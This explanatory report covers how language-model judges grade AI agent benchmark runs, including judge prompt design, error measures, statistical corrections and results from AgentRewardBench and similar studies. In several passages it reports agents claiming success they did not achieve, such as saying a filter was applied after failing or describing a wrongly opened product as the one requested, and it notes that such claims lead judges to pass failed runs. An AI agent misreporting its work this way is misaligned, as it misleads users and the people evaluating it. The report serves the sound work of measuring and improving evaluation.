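# Language Models as Judges of Task Success in Agent Benchmarks: Reliability, Judge Prompts and Cost Reporting

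## How an agent benchmark decides whether a task was done

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it open web pages, click, type and run commands. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and the main result is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completed. To calculate it, someone or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In many benchmarks, a second language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, now makes that decision.

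An agent might be asked to "Cancel my room at the Harbour Hotel for 14 June and tell me how much I get back." It opens the hotel's website, logs in, finds the booking, presses "Cancel" and replies that the room is cancelled with a full refund. A run is one such attempt, including the recorded actions, the pages the agent saw and its final answer. Papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode. If an agent attempts 100 tasks and the grader counts 28 of the runs as successful, the pass rate is 28%, even if the grader misjudged some of them.

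An agent may press "Cancel", miss the confirmation box that follows, and still report success. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a similar example to distinguish an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked your flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### People, programs and models as graders

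The most trusted grader is a person who looks through the run. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six specialists label 1,302 runs by web agents, using screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning. As a check, a second person labelled one agent's runs on one group of tasks, and the two sets of labels agreed about success only 89.3% of the time. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave every run to at least two people and brought in a third when they disagreed. Human grading takes time, and runs are getting longer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer over hundreds of steps, cites the cost of human grading as the reason many researchers use language models as judges.

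A programmed check is code that compares the agent's answer, or the final state of the system, with a stored correct one. For the hotel task, it would query the bookings database to check that the right reservation is marked "cancelled". WebArena, a widely used benchmark of 812 tasks on imitation websites, has a handwritten check for each task. Such checks are fast and cheap to run, and they return the same result every time. However, someone has to write them, the correct answer has to stay correct, and the code needs access to the place where the result appears.

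These checks sometimes pass failed attempts or reject successful ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten well-known benchmarks and found seven where a pass did not reliably mean success. In the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the check counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, changes to website layouts broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, and the checks understated one agent's success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

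Sometimes the check is too literal. Lù and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park fails, because the check accepts only "Acadia National Park."

Another kind of programmed check compares each of the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined demonstrations from a large collection of Android phone tasks and found that about 36% of them had not completed the task. Under this check, one agent also ranked above a related agent that finished far more tasks.

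An LLM judge needs a record of the run, a set of instructions and a budget for model calls, but no stored answer or script for each task. This makes it attractive when the right result is hard to specify in advance. For example, "Find me a good second-hand phone and make an offer" has many acceptable outcomes. On the live web, correct answers also change over time. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older set built on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. A benchmark can avoid this problem by asking only questions whose answers never change, but then it has to leave out current prices and most tasks that require the agent to take an action. Researchers also cannot query a real company's database to check the result.

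A language model judge is still not a better grader than a sound programmatic check. Anthropic advises using code where possible, model graders where necessary, and people to validate the rest occasionally.

### From chat answers to agent runs

The method began with chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better and compared its choices with those of 58 human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These were judgments of preference, with no fact to check. The next year, Pan and colleagues applied the method to agents, as did the WebVoyager benchmark at around the same time. Pan's team asked models whether a run had succeeded, and their better judges matched WebArena's programmed checks or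 human labels in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. They mainly wanted to improve agents, by having them retry failed tasks or by training them on approved runs. Researchers also began publishing scores based on such verdicts.

### What goes into a judge call

Xue and colleagues write the call as a function:

*O* = Evaluator(*T*, *A*, *I*)

*T* is the task description, *A* the sequence of actions, *I* the sequence of screenshots, and *O* the outcome, "Success" or "Failure". Other judges use different inputs.

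The judge's prompt usually includes the task word for word, followed by the agent's actions as short lines of text, such as click "My bookings", click "Cancel", and stop. Some judges also receive the agent's reasoning at each step.

The judge next receives evidence of what the pages showed. This may be screenshots, a log, or the accessibility tree, a text outline of everything on a page that browsers produce for screen readers. Judges differ in how much of this they receive. Pan and colleagues mostly gave theirs only the last screenshot. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives the first and last screenshots plus the final accessibility tree. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used no screenshots and cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters a step and the final page to 12,000 characters. A judge given too little evidence may never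 see the decisive moment. In the hotel case, a last page with an empty list of bookings cannot show whether the agent cancelled the right room or every room. Too much evidence can exceed what the model can take in, so Xue and colleagues' own judge, WebJudge, works in stages. One call lists the task's key requirements, further calls rate each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and only those rated 3 or higher reach the final call.

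It is harder to decide whether to show the judge the agent's final answer. For a question such as "how much do I get back?", the answer is what the judge must grade, but it is also the agent's own account of its work. Xue and colleagues withhold it, partly because some agents return none and partly because it often contains invented claims. One agent in their tests, asked to find cars for sale near a town in Michigan, presented cars in Wisconsin and California as if they fitted the request.

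Some judges also receive a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. The completion judge in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark about agents exceeding their permissions, receives the task's completion criteria. For criteria that depend on a fact, it may also receive data about what was true in the environment.

Then there are the instructions, which make up the judge prompt together with the output format. Here the designers settle what success means, and they settle it differently:

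- Pan and colleagues sort web tasks into finding information, reaching a page and changing content. The agent's reply counts only for the first kind.
- The plain prompt in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) grades the result and ignores the path. A task completed halfway through the run counts, unless the agent later undid it.
- WebJudge is strict about search filters. If the task asks for cars from 2004 to 2012 and the agent filtered for 2001 to 2012, the run fails.
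- *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* has its judge prefer concrete evidence over the agent's claims and answer "no" when in doubt. Anthropic suggests allowing "Unknown" as a verdict instead.

An agent that cancelled the hotel room after two wrong steps passes under the mobile prompt. Under a "no when in doubt" rule, the result depends on whether the record includes a confirmation page. Such a rule should produce fewer wrong passes but more wrong failures.

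Last, the judge model writes its reply, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract. Pan and colleagues ask for a line starting with "Status:" and either "success" or "failure". Lù and colleagues use tags around the verdict, and their judge also answers questions about side effects and repeated actions in the same reply. *AJ-Bench* (2026) uses the word TRUE or FALSE in double square brackets. Only the verdict counts toward the score. Pan and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind about 10% of the correct verdicts they inspected.

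### Matching an answer or judging the run

Papers use "LLM judge" for two different jobs. In the easier one, the judge compares the agent's answer with a known correct answer and only has to recognize equivalent wording, such as "the full amount" and "100%". In the harder one, there is no known answer, and the judge must determine from the run itself whether the agent did what the user asked. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents that work through screens, uses both kinds of judge. On one benchmark, a text-only judge compares the final answer with a stored one, and on two others, the judge receives the task and the last five screenshots.

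A model judge grades much more accurately when it has a reference answer, even one it wrote itself. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade solutions to maths problems, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem and then graded with its own solution as a reference. The difference is large, though the samples are tiny.

Matching an agent's answer against a stored one can miss failures. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's matching judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose stored answer was "N/A". Comparing texts also cannot establish whether a hotel room is still booked. A judge's agreement with people on whether answers match is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on whether an action was carried out, and vice versa.

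### Measuring a judge's errors

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with the true outcomes or with the best available substitute, such as expert labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the agent succeeded 20 times.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Judge fails it | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells. The last column shows them for a different set of 100 runs, in which the agent succeeded 80 times and the judge again made 12 wrong passes and 4 wrong failures.

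| Measure | Calculation | 20 successes | 80 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | correct verdicts ÷ all runs | 84/100 = 84% | 84/100 = 84% |
| Precision | right passes ÷ all passes | 16/28 = 57% | 76/88 = 86% |
| False pass rate | wrong passes ÷ runs that failed | 12/80 = 15% | 12/20 = 60% |
| False fail rate | wrong failures ÷ runs that succeeded | 4/20 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.57 | 0.41 |

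Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. In the first set, the judge passes 28% of runs, and 20% actually succeeded. Two graders assigning verdicts at random at those rates would both say "pass" 5.6% of the time (0.28 × 0.20) and both say "fail" 57.6% of the time (0.72 × 0.80), so they would agree on 63.2% of runs by chance. The judge's verdicts are correct on 84% of runs. Kappa is the judge's agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (84 − 63.2) ÷ (100 − 63.2), or 0.57. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

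In the first set, the 84% agreement comes mostly from 68 failures that the judge recognised as failures. However, 12 of its 28 passes are wrong, and the benchmark would report a pass rate of 28% for an agent that succeeded 20% of the time. The false pass rate is only 15%, but it applies to 80 runs, while only 20 runs can supply correct passes. When most runs fail, agreement can therefore be high even if the false pass rate is high enough to distort the score. With 16 errors in total and 80 failed runs, though, the false pass rate could not exceed 20%. High agreement no longer keeps that rate low once most runs succeed, as the 60% in the last column shows.

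A judge that marked every run as a failure would score almost as well on agreement, with 80% in the first set and a kappa of 0. The WebArena agent whose runs Pan and colleagues graded succeeded on only about 15% of tasks, so such a judge would have agreed with the programmed checks about 85% of the time. Their three better judges agreed 74.4%, 80.6% and 82.1% of the time. Agreement alone does not show that these judges were still more useful than one that never identifies a success. Using one of them to decide when the agent should retry raised the agent's success rate by 29% in relative terms.

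Lù and colleagues prioritize precision because developers train new agents on runs that a judge has approved, and each wrong pass teaches the agent a mistake. But precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A judge with the same 15% and 20% error rates as in the first set would have 96% precision on an agent that succeeded 80 times in 100. Precision figures from agents of different strength are therefore not directly comparable.

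### Prompt fidelity and cost per task

All of these measures apply to a particular combination of judge prompt, judge model and inputs. This report uses "prompt fidelity" to mean how closely an evaluation keeps to the combination that the benchmark specified and validated. An evaluation that runs WebJudge with its original wording but gives it only the last screenshot has low prompt fidelity, so Xue and colleagues' figures for agreement with people no longer apply to it.

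Cost per task is the average amount of money spent on one attempt. Failed attempts count in the average, so an agent that gives up early can look cheap. Anthropic lists cost per task with response time, token use (the amount of text the model processes) and error rates among the figures a team can track on a fixed set of tasks.

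## How a judge's errors change the reported pass rate

A judged pass rate adds together the successes the judge recognises and the failures it passes by mistake. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *s* the share of successful runs that the judge passes (one minus the false fail rate), and *f* the false pass rate. On average, the judge will report

*q* = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

For the earlier hypothetical set of 100 runs with 20 successes, the reported pass rate is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.28. Many papers use terms from medical testing, calling *s* the judge's sensitivity and 1 − *f* its specificity.

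The formula can also be written as *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*p*, a straight line in *p*. With the judge above, an agent that fails every task still scores *f* on average, or about 15%, and an agent that completes every task scores only *s*, or about 80%.

Whether the score comes out too high or too low depends on the agent as well as the judge. A weak agent produces many failures that the judge can wrongly pass, while a strong one produces many successes that it can wrongly reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true pass rate at which the two kinds of error balance:

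*p** = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

Below *p** the judge overstates the agent's success, and above it the judge understates it.

### A correct score from wrong verdicts

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with expert labels on 140 runs by a web agent. To show how large the effect can be, the table applies the error rates of three of these judges to two hypothetical agents, one that truly completes 40% of its tasks and one that completes 80%.

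| Judge and judge model | *s* | *f* | Reported at true 40% | Reported at true 80% | Errors cancel at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.45 | 57% | 70% | 65% |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 28% | 47% | 19% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.22 | 40% | 58% | 40% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge halves the weaker agent's score, from 57% to 28%, though the agent's behavior is unchanged. The newer model passes far fewer failures but rejects 44% of the successes.

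WebJudge would report the correct pass rate of 40% for the weaker agent because its two kinds of error cancel out. In 100 runs, it would wrongly fail about 13 of the 40 successes and wrongly pass about 13 of the 60 failures. It would therefore misjudge about 26 runs, and about a third of the runs it passed would be failures.

WebJudge's wrong passes and wrong failures no longer cancel out when the agent improves. In 100 runs with a true pass rate of 80%, WebJudge wrongly fails about 26 and wrongly passes only 4, so it reports a pass rate of 58%. A benchmark that checked its judge on mediocre agents, and found that judged and human pass rates matched, could therefore understate the pass rate of every better agent that came later. Because matching pass rates are weak evidence of a good judge, benchmarks have to publish the two error rates separately.

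### Smaller gaps and changed rankings

If a judge has the same error rates for two agents, *f* drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*s* − *f*)·(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The factor *s* − *f* is known as Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success. For the three judges in the table it is 0.31, 0.46 and 0.45. The 40-point difference between the two hypothetical agents shrinks to 12 points under the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o and to 18 under each of the other two.

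A judge's errors can shrink the measured gap between two agents without reducing the random variation from the choice of tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 300 tasks, and one truly completes 50% of them and the other 40%. With a perfect grader, and treating the two sets of runs as independent, the 10-point lead is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is usually enough to call it real. WebJudge's error rates reduce the lead to 4.5 points, or 1.1 standard errors. The benchmark would need about five times as many tasks to make the difference as clear as it is with a perfect grader.

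Shrinkage alone does not change the expected order of the agents, as long as *s* is larger than *f*. The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between agents. Suppose agent A completes 45% of its tasks and agent B 40%, and the judge passes 67% of each agent's successes. If B describes its failures more convincingly, so that the judge passes 35% of them compared with 22% of A's, the benchmark reports a pass rate of 42% for A and 48% for B.

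Judge errors have changed the ranking of real agents. Xue and colleagues tabulate scores from people and from several automatic graders on the runs collected for AgentRewardBench. On the WebArena tasks, people passed 42.3% of the runs by an agent built on GPT-4o and 33.3% of those by one built on Qwen2.5-VL. A GPT-4o judge that read the accessibility tree passed 50.0% and 52.6%, so the GPT-4o agent went from nine points ahead to 2.6 points behind. On Xue and colleagues' own benchmark, the Agent-E system ranked last of six agents when people graded the runs and fourth when WebJudge with o4-mini did. However, the bottom four agents were within 2.7 points of each other in the human scores, so their order meant little.

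### Why judging again does not help

Averaging several runs of a judge removes only the error that varies between runs. When Rosset and colleagues ran their judges three times, the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o had an average false pass rate of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging its results would therefore give a very stable pass rate of 57% for an agent whose true pass rate is 40%. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-4o three times, an agent's score typically varied by 1.1 points between runs, while the judge's scores differed from the human ones by 7.8 points on average.

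Majority voting has a similar limit, since it reduces occasional errors but makes habitual ones more likely. If a judge has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a particular failed run, taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge cuts that chance to 2.8%. If the chance is 90%, the vote raises it to 97.2%.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that judges choosing the better of two chat answers can also be consistent but biased, as a judge that always chose the first answer would be. They tested 21 judge models, showing each pair in both orders so that an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 on agreement with their own earlier verdicts, yet they favoured one position about 69% and 62% of the time, respectively.

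### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true pass rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend using it for LLM judges and estimating *s* and *f* from a calibration sample, a set of runs that both people and the judge have graded. For the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the correction lowers a reported pass rate of 57.4% to (0.574 − 0.45) / (0.76 − 0.45) = 0.40, or 40%.

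Dividing by *s* − *f* restores the gaps between agents that the judge's errors narrowed, but it also magnifies any error in the inputs. With this judge, an error of one point in the reported score moves the corrected score by more than three points. The corrected score can even be impossible. For example, a reported score of 30% would give a negative pass rate, because it is below the 45% that the judge should give an agent that always fails. An impossible result means that chance played a large part or that the error rates do not apply to this agent.

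The uncertainty of the corrected score has three sources: the limited number of judged runs, and the limited numbers of human-labelled failures and successes behind *f* and *s*. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

Var(*p*) ≈ [ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of judged runs, *m*₀ the number of labelled failures and *m*₁ the number of labelled successes. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For small samples, Lee's team recommends a slightly adjusted interval.

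If WebJudge gives an agent a 40% pass rate over 300 runs, an interval that ignores judge error is 40% plus or minus 5.5 points. The rates that Rosset's team published imply about 59 failures and 81 successes among their 140 labelled runs. Correcting for judge error and including the calibration error widens the interval to plus or minus 21 points, or roughly 19% to 61%. Judging more runs would help only a little, because the calibration sample alone contributes 17 points however many runs are judged. For the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the interval is plus or minus 33 points.

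With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using. If people labelled 140 of the new agent's own runs and ignored the judge, the interval would be plus or minus 8 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score beats human labels alone for the same number of labels. Even with unlimited judged runs, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right on about 85% of each for the corrected score to be better at any pass rate. If the judge is right on 90% of each, the corrected score is better for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chat answers, met the condition for beating human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another chat benchmark.

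The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore that a team can pay to label one calibration sample and reuse it to correct the scores of many later agents, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Using labels from the same agent

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, corrects the pass rate using the judge's average error instead of its two error rates. People label a random sample of the agent's runs, and the judge grades all the runs. If the judge passes 57% of the labelled runs and people pass 40%, the judge's pass rate is 17 points too high, so the method subtracts 17 points from the judge's pass rate on the remaining runs.

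A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

*p* = *h* + λ·(*q* − *q*ₗ)

In this formula, *h* is the human pass rate on the labelled runs, *q*ₗ is the judge's pass rate on the same runs, and *q* is its pass rate on the unlabelled ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. With the best choice of λ, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts in this setting. One reason is that PPI++ also uses *h*, which the Rogan-Gladen correction has to discard because the labels it uses may come from a different agent.

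The gain over human labels alone depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as an effective number of labels:

*N*eff = *N*lab / (1 − ρ²·(1 − *N*lab/*N*))

*N*lab is the number of labelled runs, *N* is the total number of runs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With WebJudge's error rates and a true pass rate of 40%, ρ² is about 0.20. If people label 140 runs and the judge grades another 300, the effective number of human labels is about 162, so the judge's 300 verdicts add about as much precision as 22 more human labels. The interval narrows from plus or minus 8 points to about 7.5. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge below 0.2, so on these figures WebJudge is about at the cutoff.

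Arawjo also simulated what happens when researchers skip the correction and run ordinary significance tests on judge scores. Such a test should find a difference where none exists only 5% of the time. In one set of simulations with pass-or-fail verdicts, it did so about 37% of the time, even though the judges agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level many researchers call "almost perfect". A judge with a high kappa can still pass one system slightly more often than another of equal quality, and with enough judged items that bias shows up as a statistically significant difference.

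The method depends on how the labels were collected. Arawjo asks for at least 30 randomly chosen labels per system and a judge prompt that nobody has tuned on those items. If a team labels only the runs that look suspicious, the judge's average error on them is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. Most work in this area also assumes that earlier results do not influence what people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes that assumption for rankings in which researchers use earlier results to choose the next pair of models to compare.

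### When one agent's calibration fails for another

An average error measured on one agent does not carry over to a stronger or weaker one. WebJudge's average error is zero for an agent with a true pass rate of 40%, so correcting by that average leaves the stronger agent's score at 58% when its true pass rate is 80%. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rate, since (0.58 − 0.22) / 0.45 = 0.80. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the calibration runs and the evaluated runs had different success rates, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

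However, their simulations kept *s* and *f* constant, and there is little reason to expect these rates to stay constant for agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's errors can change with the length of a run, the family of tasks, the number of tool calls and the kind of failure. Two agents can differ in all of these even when the agent's identity is hidden from the judge.

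If the judge's false pass rate for the new agent is really *f*′ rather than *f*, and *s* is unchanged, the corrected score is wrong by (*f*′ − *f*)(1 − *p*) / (*s* − *f*). With WebJudge's rates and a true pass rate of 40%, an unnoticed 10-point increase in the false pass rate adds 13 points to the corrected score.

Differences of that size occur even with a single agent. Rosset and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels on 106 runs by the same agent, Microsoft's Fara-7B, on the Online-Mind2Web tasks. WebJudge's *s* was 0.88 instead of 0.67, and its *f* was 0.40 instead of 0.22. The annotators were also different, so the tasks may not explain all of the change. At these rates, WebJudge would report 59% for the weaker hypothetical agent instead of exactly 40%.

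Their larger comparison on Online-Mind2Web included an agent built on GPT-5. WebJudge's false pass rate was 0.23 for Fara-7B and 0.49 for the GPT-5 agent, which it scored at 62%. Correcting that score with its error rates on Fara-7B raises it to 65%, further from the 49% based on the reference verdicts. But those verdicts came from another LLM judge, built by Rosset's team, that rejected about a third of the human-approved successes in their 140-run set. Some of the GPT-5 agent's supposed false passes were probably real successes, so the gap between WebJudge's error rates on the two agents may be smaller than it looks.

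Exam questions with an answer key avoid that problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used them to compare Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with an *s* − *f* of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen. When each model was calibrated separately, the Rogan-Gladen interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points and its interval excluded the true value.

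Fiedler suggests checking whether *s* − *f* differs between the models before sharing a calibration sample. That check can catch a case like biology, but the shared correction can still be wrong when the check finds no difference. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data showed no clear difference in *s* − *f*. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave a difference of about one point, but required a second set of human labels.

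## Judges compared with human labels on web tasks

Correcting a judge's scores requires knowing its error rates, which have to be measured on runs whose outcomes someone has established without the judge. For web agents, much of the evidence comes from two sets of human-labelled runs published in 2025. Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to test judges. Xue and colleagues had people grade every run to find out how good web agents were, then built WebJudge to automate the grading.

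### Twelve judges on AgentRewardBench

The AgentRewardBench runs come from five benchmarks. WebArena has imitation websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use the office software ServiceNow, while AssistantBench has questions for an agent to research on the live web. Lù and colleagues ran four language models in the same harness: GPT-4o (November 2024 version), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Qwen2.5-VL (early 2025). They did not run Llama on VisualWebArena because it reads only text.

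The team kept 196 of the 1,302 runs for development and tested the judges on the other 1,106. Their published success rates imply that the experts labeled 295 of these runs, or 27%, as successful.

The 12 judges follow three designs. Two judges are GPT-4o versions of Pan and colleagues' judge, one given a screenshot of the last page and the other a caption of it written by another model. A third, NNetNav, has a model describe how the page changed at each step, then rates the run from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or above as a success. The other nine use Lù and colleagues' own simpler prompt with different judge models. They receive the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the last page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree.

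None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, the share of the runs a judge passes that are real successes. The simple judge with GPT-4o and the accessibility tree was best, at 69.8%, and NNetNav was last, at 52.5%. The 30% of runs that Lù and colleagues describe as wrongly marked successful is a share only of the runs a judge passes. Of all 1,106 runs, the best judge wrongly passed about 106, or just under 10%. It also recognised 83.1% of the real successes (its recall). Its verdicts were correct on about 86% of the runs, compared with 73% for a judge that marks every run as failed.

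The overall figures average over large differences between benchmarks. The published precision and recall imply that the GPT-4o judge wrongly passed about 24% of the failed runs on WebArena but only 6% on WorkArena++. It missed 11% of the successes on WebArena and 44% on WorkArena++. A team that measured this judge on WebArena's imitation shops and forums and then used it on WorkArena++'s office software would have both error rates badly wrong. The AssistantBench results are weak evidence either way, because only eight of its test runs succeeded.

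Programmed checks had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any of the 12 judges, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The checks on WorkArena passed no failed runs and recognised 34 of 37 successes, while those on WorkArena++ recognised 20 of 52.

The experts also noted whether an agent had caused unintended side effects, such as buying things nobody asked for. The judges were almost useless for detecting these. Only 72 test runs had side effects, and the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree caught 66 of them, but it flagged about three quarters of all the runs. Most of the judges were much better at detecting when an agent repeated the same actions without making progress. The same GPT-4o judge did this with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 96.9%.

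### How the grader changes the scores

Judges that pass too many failures and checks that reject too many successes produce very different pass rates for the same runs. The table gives Lù and colleagues' figures, which use the simple GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | People | LLM judge | Programmed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
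| | GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| WorkArena++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4% | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 14.9% | 11.5% |
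| | Llama 3.3 | 9.2% | 5.8% | 3.5% |

Across the five benchmarks, the judge overstated every agent's score and the programmed checks understated it. The judge added 9.4 points to the Qwen agent's score but only half a point to the Llama agent's. The checks took 15 points off the GPT-4o agent's score and less than 3 off the Qwen agent's.

These uneven errors explain why the judge ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, as the previous section described. The judge passed too many of Qwen's failures. The programmed checks also ranked Qwen higher there, but because they rejected too many of GPT-4o's successes. Human labels put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead both on WebArena and on the whole set, where the judge ranked the two agents correctly and the checks did not. WebArena contributed only 78 test tasks per agent, so nine points there is seven tasks, and a new set of tasks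 might well have produced a different order. But the people, the judge and the checks all graded the same runs, so luck in the choice of tasks cannot explain why they disagreed.

These results show no sign that the GPT-4o judge was lenient with the GPT-4o agent. The judge added 4 points to that agent's overall score, fewer than it added for the Claude and Qwen agents. On WorkArena++, it lowered the GPT-4o agent's score by 7 points.

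### How judges come to pass failed runs

Lù and colleagues read through the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge and describe four common types.

An agent may misread the page and describe it wrongly. In one task, the user wanted the product page for the item in the second row and second column. The Qwen agent opened the second item in the first row, an energy drink, but wrote in its reasoning that the drink was in the requested position. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. A judge without screenshots is unlikely to notice such an error.

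The agent may also claim to have succeeded when it failed. On a WorkArena++ task, it had to filter a list by a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that the filter was in place. The judge wrote in its explanation that the agent had applied the filter.

The judge sometimes misses part of the instruction. In one task, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right one, Cocoa Puffs, added it to the cart and stopped. It told the user it had found the cereal and did not mention buying it, but the judge stated that the agent had purchased it.

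Finally, a judge may misinterpret an action. One task asked for the shortest driving time between an animal shelter and a park in Pittsburgh. The Qwen agent reached a page showing the time, but then used the action that reports a task as impossible instead of answering. The judge, which had a screenshot in this case, correctly noted that the travel time was visible and passed the run, even though the user would have received no answer.

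Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge might prevent the first two mistakes, but it would not help with the cereal or the driving time, because the judge already had the information it needed to fail those runs. Lù and colleagues do not count how often each type of mistake occurs. All four of their examples are runs that the judge wrongly passed, so they help explain why the judges overcount successes, but not why even the best judge failed 17% of the successful runs.

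An experiment with the judge's inputs also suggests that the agent's own words carry a lot of weight. The team gave the simple judge, with GPT-4o mini as its model, four versions of the last page:

| What the judge saw of the last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot and tree | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

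With neither input, the judge had only the web addresses, the actions and the agent's reasoning, but its precision was still within four points of the best version's.

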